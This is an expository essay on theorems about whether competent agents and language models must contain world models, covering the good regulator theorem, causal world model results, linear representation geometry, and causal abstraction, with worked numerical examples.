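A theorem could support Smith's universal claim in a way that experiments on particular systems cannot, because it covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. According to several theorems, a system that behaves competently must contain a model of its environment. Others concern what researchers can establish with the methods they use to read and alter networks.

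### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Their regulator observes the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The usual example, also used in the online post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, is a thermostat that adjusts the heating in response to changes in the outside temperature. The outside temperature and the heating together determine how warm the room is.

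The theorem defines success as a predictable outcome, so a thermostat that keeps a room at a constant 40°C is completely successful. It states that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to each state in one fixed way. If a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of those outcomes was already more common overall. Several responses may lead to the same outcome, but switching between them adds complexity without improving predictability, so the simplest regulator uses only one.

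Conant and Ashby call the rule that assigns a response to each state a model of the system. John Wentworth, quoted in the same post, finds the paper's title badly misleading. He says that modelling a system normally means working out its variables and structure from some information about them, and that in this sense the claim is "simply false". The rule need not even distinguish between states. If a room is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best and simplest thermostat has one fixed setting, and under the theorem that setting counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025). The regulator in the theorem also observes the current state directly and never has to remember or predict anything, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a part that represents a proposition.

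### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more informative theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

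The changes they consider are interventions on the environment, such as forcing a variable to take a particular value or reversing its value. They also consider mixtures, in which chance decides which of several interventions takes place. The agent knows which change or mixture it faces, and its success depends on a score that the observer knows. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect any of the environmental variables that influence its score.
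- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score.

The proof treats the agent as an oracle. An observer asks what the agent would do under various mixtures and looks for the point where its decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn it cannot see is wet, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The lawn is wet 80% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 30% of the time when it is off, because it sometimes rains. The observer can recover both probabilities from the bets.

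1. Ask how the agent would bet if someone switched the sprinkler on. It bets that the lawn is wet.
2. Add a probability q that someone dries the lawn instead of switching the sprinkler on. The chance of a wet lawn is now 0.8(1 − q). Raise q until the agent changes its bet, which an optimal agent does when this chance falls to one half, at q = 0.375.
3. Calculate 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.
4. Do the same with the sprinkler off and a probability q that someone soaks the lawn instead. The bet changes at q = 0.286, which gives (0.5 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286) = 0.3.

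The two figures differ, so switching the sprinkler on affects the lawn. Records of how often the sprinkler is on and the lawn is wet could not establish this, because the same correlation would arise if a wet lawn set off the sprinkler.

The words "almost all" exclude tasks with finely balanced probabilities. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the agent's scores but not their average. Changing it would never change the best decision, so an observer could learn nothing about it from the agent's decisions.

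A second theorem drops the assumption that decisions are optimal. If the agent's expected score is always within δ of the best possible, the observer can still recover an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from this model. With δ = 0.05, the betting agent may bet either way when the chance of a wet lawn is between 0.475 and 0.525, so the observer's estimate for the sprinkler could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. A third theorem shows the converse, that an accurate causal model can be used to make good decisions after any of these changes.

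The assumptions cover tasks such as prediction and classification, but exclude those in which the agent's actions change what determines its success. A robot crossing a room is therefore outside the theorem's scope. The theorem also assumes that the agent decides well under every mixture of interventions, which requires unusual adaptability. An agent that bets only in ordinary conditions need not know whether the sprinkler wets the lawn or the wet lawn sets off the sprinkler.

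### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues consider agents whose actions do affect their environment. They wrote partly in response to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state will be s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

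A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A sub-goal might be to reach a particular state on the next step, or to reach it eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Goals can offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action given the goal and everything that has happened so far. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

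The theorem says that when n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For agents with a low failure rate and deep goals, the error shrinks faster than this bound, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. Richens and colleagues call any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities a world model. Their definition does not require the estimate to be stored in a particular internal structure, and it does not cover a representation of the current state alone, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

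A sticky door shows how the proof works. The door has two states, closed and open, and the agent can push or wait. Pushing an open door always closes it, pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.7, and waiting changes nothing. The agent starts at the closed door, and an observer who does not know the figure of 0.7 gives it the following goal, for some number k:

- either wait now, and then open the door at most k times in five pushes on the closed door;
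- or push now, and then open the door more than k times in five further pushes on the closed door.

The agent closes the door again after each success. It cannot influence how many of the five pushes succeed, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and its first action reveals its choice.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
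| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | Push |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 | Push |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.837 | Push |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.528 | Push |
| 4 | 0.832 | 0.168 | Wait |

The choice changes at k = 4, because the median number of openings is 4. The observer subtracts a half from 4 and divides by the 5 pushes, which gives 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. The match is this close by luck, since any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87 would have led to the same choices. More pushes would narrow the range, and nobody has to carry them out, because the observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal.

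A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.2, it could already choose "at most 3 openings" at k = 3, since a chance of 0.472 is more than 80% of 0.528. The estimate would then be 0.5. The proof bounds such errors using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance that a count falls far from its average.

Five pushes correspond to a depth of 11, because the first action counts as one sub-goal and each push counts as two (pushing the closed door and getting the required result). The next table gives the largest possible error for the door when P = 0.7. This bound applies to a slightly different estimate, k divided by the number of pushes, which is 0.8 in the example.

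| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.205 | 0.290 | 0.648 |
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

If an agent maintains even a tenth of the best possible chance of success for very deep goals, it must have learned the probability accurately. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound on the agent's error at depth 101 with no failures would be 0.0045, over four times the true probability, so the agent could treat the door as permanently stuck.

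The theorem gives no useful bound when n = 1, and a second theorem shows that none is possible for agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent chooses optimally for every goal that it must achieve on the next step, we cannot infer anything definite about any transition probability from its policy. The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good and the policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. In the door example, an agent that wants the door open on the next step should push whether the chance of success is 0.1 or 0.9, since waiting never opens it.

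Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents chose their actions by consulting an explicit learned model, so the experiment confirms that an observer can recover a model from choices but doesn't test agents built without one.

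The knowledge an agent needs differs between the two theorems. An agent could pursue new goals involving the lawn if it knew how likely each combination of sprinkler and lawn states was after each of its actions, even if it didn't know which causes which. It would need to know the causal direction to cope with someone else interfering with the sprinkler. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

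### From a recoverable model to a stored one

The theorem about goals comes closer than any experiment to showing that something is essential to intelligent behaviour. It holds for every agent that is competent enough, whatever its design and training. But it shows that information is essential, while Smith's clause (b) is about parts.

In the sticky door example, a calculating agent stores the number 0.7 and uses it to work out which alternative is likelier. A table agent stores five entries, "push" for k = 0 to 3 and "wait" for k = 4, and looks up its first action. Both make the same choices, so the observer recovers the same probability from each.

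Changing the stored number from 0.7 to 0.2 makes the calculating agent wait instead of push for k = 1, 2 and 3, and would also affect how it pursues any other goal that involves the door. No single change to the table has all these effects. Changing the table's entry for k = 3 to "wait" lowers the recovered probability to 0.5 but leaves the agent's other choices the same. The model recovered from the table agent therefore summarises its choices but does not produce them.

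The theorem cannot distinguish these agents, because it starts from the policy and they have the same policy for these goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also observe that a capable network's activations must encode the model, since the activations determine the policy. This is true of the network as a whole, but it does not follow that any one part holds the model or that the network uses it.

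A defender of Smith could reply that a table is unrealistic. Five pushes on a door have 32 possible sequences of success and failure, and a goal can be defined as any set of these sequences, so one door allows about 4.3 billion goals. An agent that handles them all could hardly store a separate answer to each. This is a version of Nilsson's argument from limited storage, and it supports the hypothesis only in practice. But whatever replaces the table does not have to be a stored probability. The network that learned to add by rotation, for example, replaced its memorised answers with a procedure. The proof also requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of goals for each transition, and a short table would be enough for those.

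The theorem also doesn't match how AI researchers use the word "knowledge", which covers false beliefs. It recovers the environment's true probabilities, because an agent with badly mistaken ones would fail too often. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, true or false, by assuming that the agent does well according to that model. But this variant already assumes that the agent has a model. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires, but they don't show whether it has learned anything about the world.

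Researchers have to look inside an agent and intervene to find out whether it resembles the calculating agent or the table agent. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because requiring the agent to respond sensibly to changes in its representation of the world already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who assume a sensible response. In the Othello-GPT experiments, the researchers observed that response, and the network could have failed to give it.

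Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that see only part of their environment, which the earlier theorem did not. *What Capable Agents Must Know* concerns robust decisions under uncertainty. Extending the theorem to more kinds of agent makes its claim about information more general, but a result that reasons from behaviour alone still won't show how that information relates to the agent's internal parts.

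### Directions that read and directions that change

Other theorems start from a system's parts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch examined how reading a concept in a language model relates to changing it. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the 2024 paper's framework.

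At its last step, a language model has one list of numbers for the text so far, λ, and another for each possible next token y, γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the power λ·γ(y), where the dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. For two tokens, such as "king" and "queen", it follows that

ln [ P(king) / P(queen) ] = λ · (γ(king) − γ(queen))

The difference between the two token lists is therefore a direction that measures how strongly the text favours the male word. If other such pairs differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman", one direction m measures the concept for all of them.

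The direction that changes a concept must also leave unchanged any concept that can vary independently. For example, adding the male–female direction to λ should shift the balance between "king" and "queen" without affecting whether the next word is English or French. In a model whose vectors have only two numbers, let m₁ = (1, 0) measure male against female, and m₂ = (1, 1) measure English against French.

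| Added to λ | Change in male/female reading | Change in English/French reading |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the direction that measures male/female | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

Steering with the direction that measures the male/female concept also changes the language. The direction that changes only the male/female concept is (1, −1), which no probe for that concept would have found. An accurate probe can therefore give a poor steering direction, as Marks and Tegmark found with directions for truth.

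The theorem connects the two kinds of direction by changing the inner product, the rule that determines which directions count as perpendicular. Under the ordinary rule, u and w are perpendicular when u·w = 0, but a suitable matrix M gives a different rule, u·(Mw) = 0. Park and colleagues choose M so that the measuring directions of independent concepts are perpendicular, and call the result a causal inner product. In the example, M = [1 −1; −1 2] works because Mm₂ = (0, 1) and m₁·(0, 1) = 0.

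Multiplying a measuring direction by M then gives the direction that changes the same concept. Here Mm₁ = (1, −1), the direction in the middle row of the table. This works because m₂·(Mm₁) = 0 means both that the measuring directions are perpendicular under the new rule and that adding Mm₁ does not change the reading for the second concept. One can also rewrite both lists of numbers in new coordinates, in which a single direction both measures and changes a concept. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this result as unifying probing and steering.

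The theorem links reading a representation to showing that it has effects, but its scope is narrow. It assumes that the concepts have linear representations. It applies to the last step before the output, where the arithmetic is simple, and to contrasts between words, which are not propositions. It does not guarantee that a change to λ would carry over to a different task.

The model's outputs also don't determine the inner product. Many changes of coordinates leave every output probability the same but alter which directions are perpendicular, so researchers need an assumption about which concepts vary independently. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. If all representations related by such changes of coordinates are treated as equivalent,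 researchers can still ask whether pairs of words differ in parallel directions, but not what the angle between two concepts is.

Some of this structure may be recoverable from behaviour. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a 2024 theorem about language models that all assign the same probability to any given text. Under certain conditions, a linear property of the relevant kind holds in all of these models or in none. In the sticky door case, identical behaviour revealed nothing about the agents' parts. The theorem differs because it compares only models of a particular form, while the calculating agent and the table agent work in entirely different ways.

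### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more general theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm has variables that affect one another and eventually the output. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and if corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have corresponding results.

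One task used to test the theory presents two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The map assigns "the left pair matches" to a particular aspect of the network's activations, and researchers test this assignment with swaps.

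1. Run the network on a first input, in which both pairs match. The answer is "yes".
2. Run it on a second input, in which the left pair does not match, and save the activations.
3. Use the map to copy only the part that stands for the left pair from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the network now answers "no", as the algorithm would if someone changed that one variable.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. Activation patching is a special case of this swapping procedure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that researchers settle for approximate abstraction because large networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly.

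Causal abstraction seems well suited to Smith's hypothesis because it tests both clauses together. "The left pair matches" is a proposition, the map is the key for reading it, and the swap tests whether the part that the key identifies has the right effects. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that success in this test means nothing if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Their theorem has five assumptions:

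- The possible inputs form a countable list, as all finite texts do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

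Under these assumptions, every algorithm that performs the task is an abstraction of the network. The result covers swaps that use values the network or algorithm would produce on some input, with or without other such swaps. Researchers usually test swaps of this kind.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because no layer loses information, the activations identify the input. The map can therefore calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm and assign it to one coordinate, while the remaining coordinates preserve everything else. A swap may create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map must translate this combination back into activations, and these can be ones that lead to the algorithm's answer, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

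In the matching task, suppose a network never computes whether the left pair matches. When a researcher inserts "the left pair does not match" into a run in which both pairs match, the map can supply activations that already lead to "no". The network then gives the predicted answer, but the map has computed it.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that cannot perform the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested some of these separately. They used maps of varying complexity, the most powerful of which were neural networks. On the matching task, a powerful map achieved over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. In a trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which might suggest that the network represents the matches mainly in its first layers. But the more powerful map was nearly perfect at every layer, so the difference between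 layers disappeared.

They also used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two people named. Powerful maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-weight model, one such map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

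As described earlier, an arbitrary key makes it possible to read facts about dinosaurs into a payroll program. The theorem shows that intervening through an arbitrary key does not solve this problem. Clause (b) is supposed to hold whether or not anyone reads the parts, but this test of it still depends on a reading. Interventions that need no learned map, such as deleting a line of Prolog or copying a whole layer's activations, avoid the problem, but they reveal less about what a part represents.

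### Which maps to allow

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations and then treat some of the resulting coordinates as the variable. Such a map cannot supply different activations for every case, so its success is informative. But Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps. They recommend deciding case by case, based on whether there is reason to believe the network encodes the concept linearly.

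Many concepts seem to have linear representations, but language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A search for a single direction per concept could miss these shapes. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn suggest a broader definition, in which a representation is linear if one can add and scale it, even if it occupies several dimensions. A circle may still qualify under this definition.

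A stronger justification for restricting the map would come from how the network itself computes. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use information that a linear map can extract. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer map, the next layer cannot use that variable directly, but several later layers together might still decode it. This is a reason to use maps no more powerful than the part of the network that has to use the result, but those maps do not always have to be linear.

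Researchers can also check how much of the success is due to the map by applying the same type of map to a network with random weights. If the map works equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. This check resembles the control tasks for probes, which give words random labels. Linear maps need it too, because they were sometimes more accurate on the task than the network itself, which suggests that they had partly learned the task.

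Finally, a map should work on cases that weren't used to build it. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists for a given network and set of inputs, and the proof constructs it using complete information about both. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map for the Pythia models on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map based on the model's representation of name order should have worked for any names.
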